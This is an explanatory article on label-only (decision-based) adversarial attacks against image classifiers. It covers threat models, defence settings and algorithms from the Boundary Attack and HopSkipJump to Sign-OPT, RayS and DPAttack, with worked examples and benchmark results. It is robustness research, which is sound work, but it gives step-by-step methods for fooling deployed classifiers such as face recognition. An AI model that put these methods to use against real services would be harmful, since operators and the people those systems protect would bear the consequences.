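# Decision-based black-box attacks and the defence settings they call for

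## What attackers can see and what a defence setting is

A decision-based attack tries to fool a machine-learning classifier by sending it inputs and reading only the labels it returns. These classifiers are mostly neural networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles) or the thousand in ImageNet. The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a small change to the pixel values. Many defences against such attacks have settings that someone must choose, such as how much random noise to add, when to switch the defence on, or how much weight to give one network over another. A setting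 that works against an attacker who can look inside the model may work poorly against one who sees only labels.

### Distance and the decision boundary

Two distances measure how much an attacker has changed an image. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, here scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation is the list of changes to those numbers. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of that list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change. If an attacker changes two of the numbers by 0.03 and 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation measures 0.05 in l2 and 0.04 in l-infinity.

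The two measures can give very different values over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives an l2 length of about 1.74. The usual limits for this dataset, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also uses, are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. A perturbation that just meets the l-infinity limit can therefore be more than three times the l2 limit.

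The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top label changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from this case. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks the class by the sign. The l2 distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For example, a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.8) with w = (3, 4) and b = −4 has a score of 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1. The length of w is 5, so the image lies 0.2 from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary runs along w. Subtracting (0.12, 0.16) from x brings the score to exactly zero, and any further step in that direction flips the label. Under l-infinity, the smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers both pixels by the same amount, which is the score divided by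 the sum of the absolute weights, 1/7 or about 0.143.

A deep network has a curved boundary between many classes, so no such formula gives the distance. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step just described, and repeats until the label changes. In the 2015 experiments, it found perturbations roughly a fifth the size of those found on the same networks by the fast gradient sign method, an earlier single-step attack. Only the quality of the search differed. Any perturbation size that an attack reports is an upper bound on the true distance, and a poor search gives a loose bound.

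### What the attacker reads

Brendel and colleagues sorted attacks by the information that each one uses, and the sorting has lasted.

| Type of attack | What the attacker obtains | What the attacker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (white-box) | The model itself, and so the gradient of its loss with respect to every input value | Moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss |
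| Score-based | Class probabilities or other scores for each input sent | Estimates the gradient from changes in the scores, or searches at random for changes that help |
| Transfer-based | A substitute model, or data with which to train one | Builds adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target |
| Decision-based (label-only, hard-label) | The top label for each input sent | Finds where the label changes, usually starting from an image that already has a wrong label, and works back towards the original |

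All attack types except the gradient-based one count as black-box. An attacker who holds the model can compute all its scores, and those scores reveal the label, so a white-box attacker could also run any label-only attack. More access can therefore never make an attacker weaker, but existing algorithms do not always use it well. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and adapted a leading score-based one to services that reveal only the top class's confidence. SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores this confidence, mostly outperformed the adapted attack.

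Operators decide how much a service returns. Some services return scores for every class, others only for the few most likely classes, and a face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "mismatch". *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a defender can easily hamper score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. The label is harder to withhold because the service exists to provide it.

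In the threat model of *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label for each query and has no access to architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data, with or without a defence installed. The attacker also has at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) likewise allows access only to the top label. An attacker with such limited access may still know how the defence works. The evaluation checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks researchers to assume this knowledge, and an attack designed with it is an adaptive attack.

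### Two goals an attack may have

The usual gradient-based yardstick is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to both attack and defence. In its l-infinity form it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
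3. If the total change now exceeds the permitted limit, pull it back to the nearest permitted change.

On the two-pixel image above, PGD lowers both pixels. With a limit of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, from 1 to 0.3, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. With a limit of 0.15, the score can fall by 1.05, so the label flips.

PGD looks for any wrong label within a fixed perturbation limit. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no limit set beforehand. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these two families FixedBudget and MinNorm. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) formulates score-based attacks as a search within a fixed limit. Its general formulation of decision-based attacks is MinNorm, minimising the distance to the original while keeping the label wrong. Decision-based attacks are formulated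 this way because a label that stays correct gives the attacker no sign of progress within the limit, whereas he can always measure how far his image is from the original. Some label-only attacks do use a fixed limit, however.

Average perturbation sizes from PGD and from a minimum-norm attack are not directly comparable. If an image lies 0.01 from the boundary and PGD's limit is 0.03, PGD may well return a perturbation of 0.03, because a larger change raises the loss further. That size reflects the limit the experimenter set, whereas the size from a minimum-norm attack estimates the distance to the boundary. Cinà and colleagues similarly object that neither the success rate at one limit nor the median perturbation size allows a direct comparison between the two families of attack. For attacks without a limit, the 2019 checklist advises researchers to report distortion instead of success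 rate, since every attack should succeed with enough distortion.

Papers also measure perturbation size differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the perturbation's squared l2 length divided by the number of input values, so an attack that needs perturbations twice as long gets a score four times as high. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the image.

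### Accuracy and the query budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, perturbation limit and, for black-box attacks, query budget. Both can be calculated from one list of distances. Suppose an attack finds minimum l2 perturbations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for three images, and the model misclassifies a fourth without any attack, which counts as a distance of zero. Clean accuracy is 75%. At a limit of 0.5, the model classifies only one image correctly, so robust accuracy is 25%. If a weaker attack on the same model finds 0.6 instead of 0.4, robust accuracy at that limit rises to 50%.

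Comparing defences at a single limit can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 defended CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking when the l2 limit differed from the usual one. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against the limit, which gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as the limit increases.

*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at the limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 27% to 64% for robust models at that limit, with clean accuracies of 82% to 94%. The highest robust accuracies differ, so neither range can represent the whole field. Other models may also exceed 70.69%, because *Auto-ART* attributes that figure to a model by Wang and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a Wang model fifth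 on the leaderboard, with a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place.

The query budget is the number of inputs that the attacker may send. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion all restrict it, though Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model on his own hardware can query it without limit. In experiments, the 2024 small-query work allows between 100 and 1,000 queries, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) allows 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, and label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands. Research on gradient-based attacks uses "query" differently. Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the model as a query, but a label-only attacker cannot make a backward pass.

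### Defences and their settings

Adversarial training, the standard defence, changes the model's weights. During training, PGD turns each batch of images into adversarial examples, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as two nested problems, where the inner one finds the perturbation with the highest loss and the outer one finds the weights that minimise that loss. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against weaker black-box transfer attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and *VanillaBench* finds a substantial loss even when it compares each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture.

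Other defences act when a query arrives and don't change the weights, so an operator can adjust them without retraining. Three settings come up repeatedly.

Noise strength, written sigma, is the standard deviation of the random noise that a defence adds to each input value. For a linear classifier, the chance that this noise changes an image's label depends only on the ratio of sigma to the image's distance from the decision boundary. The two-pixel image lies 0.2 from the boundary, so noise with a sigma of 0.02 practically never changes its label, while a sigma of 0.2 changes it about 16% of the time.

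Conditional defences act only when the classifier's confidence falls below an activation threshold, tau. If tau is 0.8, the defence processes an image that the classifier labels with 60% confidence but not one that it labels with 95% confidence. Raising tau applies the defence to more queries, including more harmless ones.

When a defence combines several parts, such as an accurate network and a robust, adversarially trained one, the component weight, alpha, is one part's share of the final output. Suppose the accurate network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the robust network gives it 0.3, with "dog" taking the rest in both. If the robust network has an alpha of 0.5, the mixture gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. If its alpha is 0.75, "cat" drops to 0.45 and the answer becomes "dog".

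Defences that use noise make PGD harder, because a gradient computed under one random draw may point the wrong way under the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, was developed for an unrelated problem. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would take for a rifle from many viewpoints. At each step they sampled several random transformations, computed the gradient under each and followed the average. The same averaging works on a defence's randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part, using expectation over transformation against the random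 ones and other techniques against the rest.

*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that averaging gradients made no difference against a defence that randomly perturbs its inputs, as one would expect if the randomness had not been distorting the gradient much. An attacker who sees only labels has no gradients to average. He can send the same image several times and take the majority label, but each repetition uses up part of his query budget.

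## How attacks that see only the label work

Label-only attacks start from a wrongly labelled image and move towards the original. They stay close to the decision boundary because a tiny change can flip the label only there. They differ in how they choose the next point and how many queries that choice takes. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label is enough for an untargeted attack.

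### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first effective label-only attack on networks of ImageNet size. An untargeted run starts from noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random, and draws again if the classifier happens to give the noise the original's label. A targeted run starts from any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats four steps:

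1. Draw a random perturbation and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Move by that perturbation, then adjust the result so that it lies exactly as far from the original as before. This is a sideways step along a sphere centred on the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

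Every accepted move brings the image a little closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The procedure needs only a yes-or-no test, so the attacker can replace "the label is wrong" with another condition, such as "the true class is not in the top five predictions".

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the step, so the attack shortens it. If about half or more do, the attack tries longer steps. It shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed and lengthens it when too many do. Close to the original, only very small inward steps still succeed, and the attack has converged once their length falls to zero.

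The walk can end very near the original image. On a CIFAR-10 network, its median score was slightly lower than that of DeepFool, which uses gradients. But getting this close takes a great many queries. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) recorded about 220,000 queries per image for an average l2 distance of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, and about 261,000 for a distance of 3.77 on ImageNet. Much of this effort is wasted because the attack discards failed steps, even though they show which way the correct class lies.

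### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the failed steps to use. Their attack starts much as the Boundary Attack does, except that an untargeted run blends more and more noise into the original until the label changes. Each round then has three parts:

1. A binary search finds the boundary on the line between the original and the current image. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats, always stopping on the wrong-label side.
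2. The attacker sends a batch of probes, which are copies of the boundary point with a small random change, and combines the returned labels into an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class.
3. The image moves in that direction. If the new label is correct, the attack halves the step until the label is wrong.

The next binary search pulls the image back towards the original. The direction estimate in the second part is an average of the random probe directions, each weighted by its label:

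direction = (1/B) × [φ(x_t + δu_1)·u_1 + … + φ(x_t + δu_B)·u_B]

Here x_t is the boundary point in round t, the u's are random vectors of length 1, B is the number of probes and δ is the probe radius. The weight φ is +1 if the probe gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. These weights shift the average towards the wrong-label probes and away from the others, so it points roughly at right angles to the boundary, which is also the direction of the gradient there.

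The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how moving away from the original and then back can bring the image closer to it. The classifier's score is 3a + 4b − 4 for pixel values a and b, the original is (0.6, 0.8), and the nearest boundary point is 0.2 away. An attacker who starts from (0.6, 0), where the score is −2.2, finds the boundary at (0.6, 0.55), which is 0.25 from the original. From there, the attacker probes left, right, down and up. Going left or down lowers the score, so those probes return the wrong label and count +1, while the other two count −1. The weighted average of the four directions is (−0.5, −0.5), about 8 degrees off the true perpendicular. A step of 0.25 in this direction leads to roughly (0.42, 0.37), and a binary search from there back towards the original stops 0.206 away from it, so one round removes most of the excess distance. Real images have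 thousands of dimensions, where random probes give a much less accurate direction.

Chen and colleagues derive rules for all the quantities involved, so the attacker has almost nothing to tune. In this table, n is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

| Quantity | Rule in round t | Value for a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| Probe radius | Distance from the original to the image where the latest binary search began, divided by n | About 0.0003 at an l2 distance of 1 |
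| Binary search tolerance | n^(−3/2) of the search interval for l2, n^(−2) for l-infinity | 18 queries per search for l2, 24 for l-infinity |
| Number of probes | 100 × √t | 100 in round 1, 200 in round 4, 500 in round 25 |
| First step tried | Distance from the original to the boundary point, divided by √t | Half that distance in round 4 |

The probe radius has to balance two errors. With a large radius, the probes reach places where the boundary has curved away, which biases the average. The bound that Chen and colleagues prove on this bias depends on the radius multiplied by n, so a radius proportional to 1/n stops the bound from growing with n. With a very small radius, the probes may not cross the gap that the binary search leaves between its stopping point and the boundary. They then all return the same label and the average contains no information, so the search tolerance has to be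 very fine. When the labels are lopsided but not identical, the attack subtracts the mean label from each weight and divides by B − 1 instead of B, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

At a radius of 0.0003, these probes change a typical pixel value by about 0.000006, whereas one step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 0.004. The rules therefore assume a classifier that accepts unrounded values and always gives the same input the same label. PopSkipJump, a later variant, adapts the procedure to classifiers whose labels vary at random.

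The step rule comes from a convergence proof. If the step is the current distance divided by t^q, where t is the iteration number and q is between 1/2 and 1, and the attacker knows the exact gradient, the line from the original ends up perpendicular to the boundary. That makes the end point a candidate for the nearest boundary point, though it may be only locally nearest. In practice, the attack uses q = 1/2, at the edge of the range the theorem covers. For l-infinity attacks, the step uses only the sign of each entry in the estimated direction, and the binary search clips pixel values instead of moving along a straight line.

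HopSkipJump can complete about five rounds in 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet (a standard image network) on that dataset, its median l2 distance from the original image was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians were 2.78 and 0.27. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median fell from 9.75 to 0.84 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's fell from 36.86 to 2.71. Targeted attacks were much slower. HopSkipJump's targeted median on ImageNet was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a poor local minimum.

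### Searching over directions

HopSkipJump moves a point. The ray-search attacks instead choose a direction from the original and ask how far away the boundary lies along it. Cheng and colleagues introduced this formulation in their 2018 paper, with an attack called OPT. For an original x and a direction d, they define

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 at which x + r·d/|d| has a wrong label

and search for the direction with the smallest g. In the two-pixel example, g is 0.25 straight down, 0.333 to the left and 0.2 along the perpendicular. The label jumps from one class to another, but g usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so ordinary optimisation methods can work on it.

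The attacker can compute g(d), the distance to the boundary in direction d, from labels alone. Along a new direction, he tests points at increasing distances until the label changes, then locates the change by binary search. If he already has a value for a neighbouring direction, he starts there and moves out or in by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. To update d, OPT adds a small random vector βu, measures g again and computes (g(d + βu) − g(d))/β times u. It averages 20 such estimates and moves d in the direction opposite to the average. Because the method doesn't need the classifier to be smooth, it also works on decision-tree models, which have no gradient.

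OPT's weakness is the number of queries each measurement takes. One value of g takes tens of queries, so one averaged estimate takes hundreds. On CIFAR-10, OPT reached an average distance of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries. This distance is slightly smaller than the Boundary Attack's with 220,000 queries, but 134,000 is still far too many for most attackers. In the HopSkipJump experiments, OPT's median distance on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 2.07 at 1,000 queries.

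Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, observed that the attacker can do without the size of the change in g and needs only its sign, which takes a single query. He turns the direction slightly and tests the point at the old distance:

- If x + g(d)·(d + εu)/|d + εu| has a wrong label, the boundary is nearer in the new direction, so g has fallen.
- If that point has the correct label, the attack takes the boundary to be farther away, so g has risen.

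In the two-pixel example, g is 0.25 in the direction straight down. Tilting this direction slightly to the left gives (−0.1, −1), and the point 0.25 away in the new direction is about (0.575, 0.551). Its score is −0.07, so the label is wrong and the boundary must be nearer than 0.25. The boundary is 0.234 away, but the attacker doesn't need to know that. A tilt to the right gives a score of +0.08 and the correct label, which suggests that the boundary is farther than 0.25. This second inference could fail if the ray enters and leaves a wrong-label region before the tested point, but a small tilt from a known boundary point makes this unlikely.

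Sign-OPT runs this one-query test on 200 random vectors and estimates the gradient of g by adding up the vectors, each multiplied by the sign its test returned. It measures g precisely again only after it has moved d. On a CIFAR-10 network it reached an l2 distance of 0.26 within 4,000 queries, compared with 0.77 for OPT and 3.12 for the Boundary Attack. On ImageNet it reached 2.99 within 30,000 queries, while the other two were still near 17. The one-query test seems to account for much of the gain, since it also reduced the number of queries a different optimiser needed. SVM-OPT, a more elaborate variant that looks for a direction consistent with all the collected signs, performed about the same.

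HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT come from different formulations, but their estimates are similar. Both average random vectors with weights of +1 or −1, using one label near a boundary point to set each weight. HopSkipJump places its probes all around that point, while Sign-OPT keeps them at a constant distance from the original. The two also performed similarly when Cheng and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases ended closer to the original.

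### Flipping signs instead of estimating gradients

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate. The attack is designed for the l-infinity distance. Earlier experiments had found that PGD's solutions under this distance mostly change every pixel by the full permitted amount, up or down, so RayS considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, flips the signs of a block of entries, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. The first block is the whole image. The attack then divides the image into two blocks, four, eight and so on, because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

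A fast check saves most of the queries. After each flip, RayS tests the new direction at the best distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the flip has not helped, and the attack drops it after that one query. It runs a binary search only if the label is wrong. On the two-pixel image, flipping both entries gives (−1, −1), and the boundary lies 0.143 away in l-infinity, which is the true minimum. The attack next flips one entry back to get (1, −1). Moving 0.143 in that direction lowers the score only from 1 to 0.857, so the label stays correct and the attack drops the flip after one query.

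Sign-OPT makes nearly the same check as RayS but uses every answer, good or bad, as one vote in its gradient estimate. RayS acts on each answer immediately, has no step size to set, and does not depend on an average over hundreds of probes. Chen and Gu also tested RayS on defences that had reported high robust accuracy under PGD, and it lowered that accuracy by as much as 28% on some of them. A label-only attack can therefore be a stronger test than PGD when a defence interferes with gradients.

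### Geometric methods and smaller search spaces

Another family of attacks exploits the shape of the boundary. SurFree, published in 2021, tries directions chosen by geometric reasoning and never estimates a gradient. GeoDA relies on the boundary's low curvature and treats it as flat around the current point. CGBA searches along a semicircle in a two-dimensional plane. A semicircle makes sense because, if the boundary is a straight line in that plane, its nearest point to the original lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. In the two-pixel example, the circle whose diameter joins (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.55) passes through (0.48, 0.64), which is the nearest boundary point.

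Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, tested several of these methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. On both networks they attacked, SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, GeoDA reached a mean l2 distance of 20.1 after 2,000 queries, compared with 44.5 for HopSkipJump. On a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, GeoDA's lead after 2,000 queries was smaller, and after 10,000 it was far behind HopSkipJump. These shortcuts evidently work better on some decision boundaries than on others.

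QEBA makes a simpler change to HopSkipJump that has a larger effect. An ImageNet image has well over 100,000 values, and HopSkipJump's random probes spread a small change over all of them. QEBA keeps the same procedure but draws the probes from a much smaller space, for example one that contains only smooth, low-frequency patterns. On Inception-v4, this reduced the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 11.65 to 3.66.

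### Momentum and surrogate models

Xu and colleagues' main contribution, published in December 2025, is ARS-OPT, a faster ray search. Sign-OPT uses plain gradient descent, which adjusts the search direction using only the latest gradient estimate. ARS-OPT adds momentum, a running record of earlier updates. In each round, it mixes the current direction with this record to get a look-ahead direction, estimates the gradient there, and updates both the current direction and the record.

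ARS-OPT starts its gradient estimate as Sign-OPT does, with one query per random vector. It then measures how steeply g changes along the combined direction. It uses this slope unscaled to update the search direction, but scales it up to update the momentum because an estimate from q probes captures, on average, only part of the true gradient. The scaling factor is n/((2/π)(q − 1) + 1), or about 24 for a CIFAR-10 image and 200 probes.

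PARS-OPT, the second version, also uses surrogate models, the substitute networks of transfer-based attacks. The attacker finds the surrogate's own boundary along the current direction, computes the gradient there of the gap between the true class and its strongest rival, and adds this vector to the random ones. The attack sets the vector's weight by measuring the slope of the target's g along it, so a useless surrogate wastes some queries but has little influence. Earlier attacks that used surrogates include SQBA, the small-query attack of 2024, which combines surrogate gradients with HopSkipJump's estimate, and Prior-OPT, PARS-OPT's closest predecessor, which lacks the momentum.

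The comparison covered 13 earlier attacks, with budgets of up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The table gives mean l2 distances for some of the untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models. "Smaller space" means the attack draws its random vectors from a space with fewer dimensions than the image.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
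|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA (smaller space) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S (smaller space) | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

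Momentum alone gives mixed results. ARS-OPT beats Sign-OPT on the Swin Transformer, but on Inception-v4 it falls slightly behind from 4,000 queries onwards. Searching a smaller space and using surrogates bring much larger gains. Surrogates help most when queries are scarce. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT's lead over QEBA, which needs no surrogate, shrinks to 0.61 by 10,000 queries.

Surrogates can even make targeted attacks worse. After 20,000 queries against the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S reached 3.79 without a surrogate and 4.80 with two (lower is better). QEBA reached 8.91 and Sign-OPT 19.95, so combining momentum with a smaller search space made a clear difference here.

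Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can serve as a classifier. They counted an attack as successful if the l2 distance was below √(0.001n), which is about 12.3 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT with two surrogates on 73.4% and PARS-OPT with the same two on 78.8%. Most of the gain again came from the surrogates. They also report the best results for their own attacks on defended ImageNet models, but there they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and an attacker without such a model might do worse.

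The paper also proves faster convergence than Sign-OPT. After T rounds, the gap between g and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that g is smooth and convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in. Neither property is guaranteed for a deep network, and the Inception-v4 results show that the faster rate does not always lead to a smaller perturbation.

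### Attacks with fewer than a hundred queries

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, is about much smaller budgets. Its attack, DPAttack, builds on RayS and a successor, ADBA. RayS runs a binary search for each promising flip, whereas ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately and compares the results at the same distance. DPAttack changes the starting direction and how the attack divides the image into blocks.

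To choose a starting direction, the attack splits the image into small squares and describes each as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It measures how strongly each pattern varies from square to square, draws random noise with the same variation, turns that noise back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each pixel value. This uses only the image and takes no queries. On a ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 for RayS's.

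The reasoning behind this start is that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images. The paper's measurements only partly support this. For brightness, to which all the tested networks were most sensitive, the correlation was 0.81 on a vision transformer and 0.70 on an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 on the ResNet-50. The start still worked well on the ResNet-50, so something else may be contributing, perhaps that the noise comes in coherent patches.

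After initialisation, DPAttack flips signs as RayS does, but it never splits a run of neighbouring values that share a sign. RayS cuts the image into equal parts regardless of these runs, and flipping a part whose values have conflicting effects achieves little. Treating runs as units also shrinks the search, because an ImageNet image of about 150,000 values has roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs, depending on the size of the squares.

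The main test used 200 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded within the budget. The DPAttack row is for the version that chooses the square size separately for each image.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
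| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 |

DPAttack has a large advantage at 50 queries, but it disappears by 5,000. This is consistent with an attack whose main strength is a good start, since slower methods eventually catch up. The version that chooses the size of its squares uses about 15 queries to do so, so it achieves nothing on the smallest budgets. A version with a fixed size succeeded on 37% of the images within 10 queries, but that size was chosen because it had the best average success rate across the tested budgets, which biases the result upward. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, DPAttack fooled a large CLIP model on 39.5% of images within 50 queries, compared with 7.5% for ADBA.

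The HopSkipJump row is hard to reconcile with the attack's original results. In 2019, Chen and colleagues measured a median l-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so more than half of their images were well inside the limit of 0.05. In the 2026 table, only 21% are within that limit. Different images, network weights or attack settings could all contribute to the difference. HopSkipJump would also do badly here if its l2 version was used. RayS and ADBA are the safer baselines for judging the gain.

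No test has directly compared the new ray search with DPAttack. Xu and colleagues left RayS out of their 13 baselines, presumably because it handles only untargeted l-infinity attacks, and the DPAttack experiments include neither ARS-OPT nor PARS-OPT. The new ray search minimises l2 distance over thousands of queries, while DPAttack tries to find any success within a fixed l-infinity limit after a few dozen, so neither set of results shows which is stronger.

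DPAttack's lead nearly disappears against adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.5% of images on a robust ImageNet network, compared with 44.5% for RayS, a difference of eight images out of 200. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 21.0% and 20.5%, a difference of one image.

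## Why label-only attacks often end with larger perturbations

A gradient gives the attacker one number for every pixel value, or 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. A label-only attacker learns from each query only whether the classifier was right or wrong, so he has to estimate a direction from many queries. If he has few queries, the estimate is poor and the perturbation is larger than necessary.

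### How badly a few labels aim

The error has a simple formula if the boundary is flat. Suppose the attacker starts at a point exactly on such a boundary in d dimensions, sends B probes in random directions, and averages those directions, weighting each by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, as HopSkipJump does. The true direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

1. A random direction of length 1 has only a small component along the perpendicular. Its average size is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0144 for d = 3,072.
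2. The label reveals the sign of that component. After weighting, every probe adds about 0.0144 in the right direction, so the average of all B probes also has a component of about 0.0144.
3. The rest of each probe direction points sideways at random. These parts mostly cancel, and the average keeps a sideways length of about 1/√B, which is 0.1 for 100 probes.
4. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is the useful component divided by the total length. With m = 2/(πd), it is about √(m/(m + 1/B)).

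The cosine is 1 when the estimated direction matches the shortest path to the boundary and 0 when the two are at right angles. A straight line from the original image along the estimated direction meets the boundary at 1/cosine, or √(1 + πd/(2B)), times the shortest distance.

| Probes | Cosine, CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Distance ÷ shortest distance | Cosine, ImageNet (d = 150,528) | Distance ÷ shortest distance |
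|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

On the same flat boundary, a white-box attacker needs one gradient to find the shortest path. To come within 10% of the shortest distance, a label-only attacker needs about 23,000 probes for a CIFAR-10 image and about 1.1 million for an ImageNet image. It needs so many because the images have so many dimensions. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, four probes gave a direction only 8 degrees off, and a straight line along it would be 1% longer than the shortest path.

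Label-only attacks often end with larger perturbations partly because each probe gives only the sign of the change in the classifier's score, not its size. If the classifier is linear and returns its score, an attacker can recover the whole gradient exactly by changing one pixel value at a time. Labels don't allow exact recovery, even with one probe per dimension. For q probes at right angles to one another in d dimensions, Xu and colleagues derive an expected squared cosine of ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1)/d between the estimated and true gradients. With 3,072 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, one per dimension, the cosine is about 0.80.

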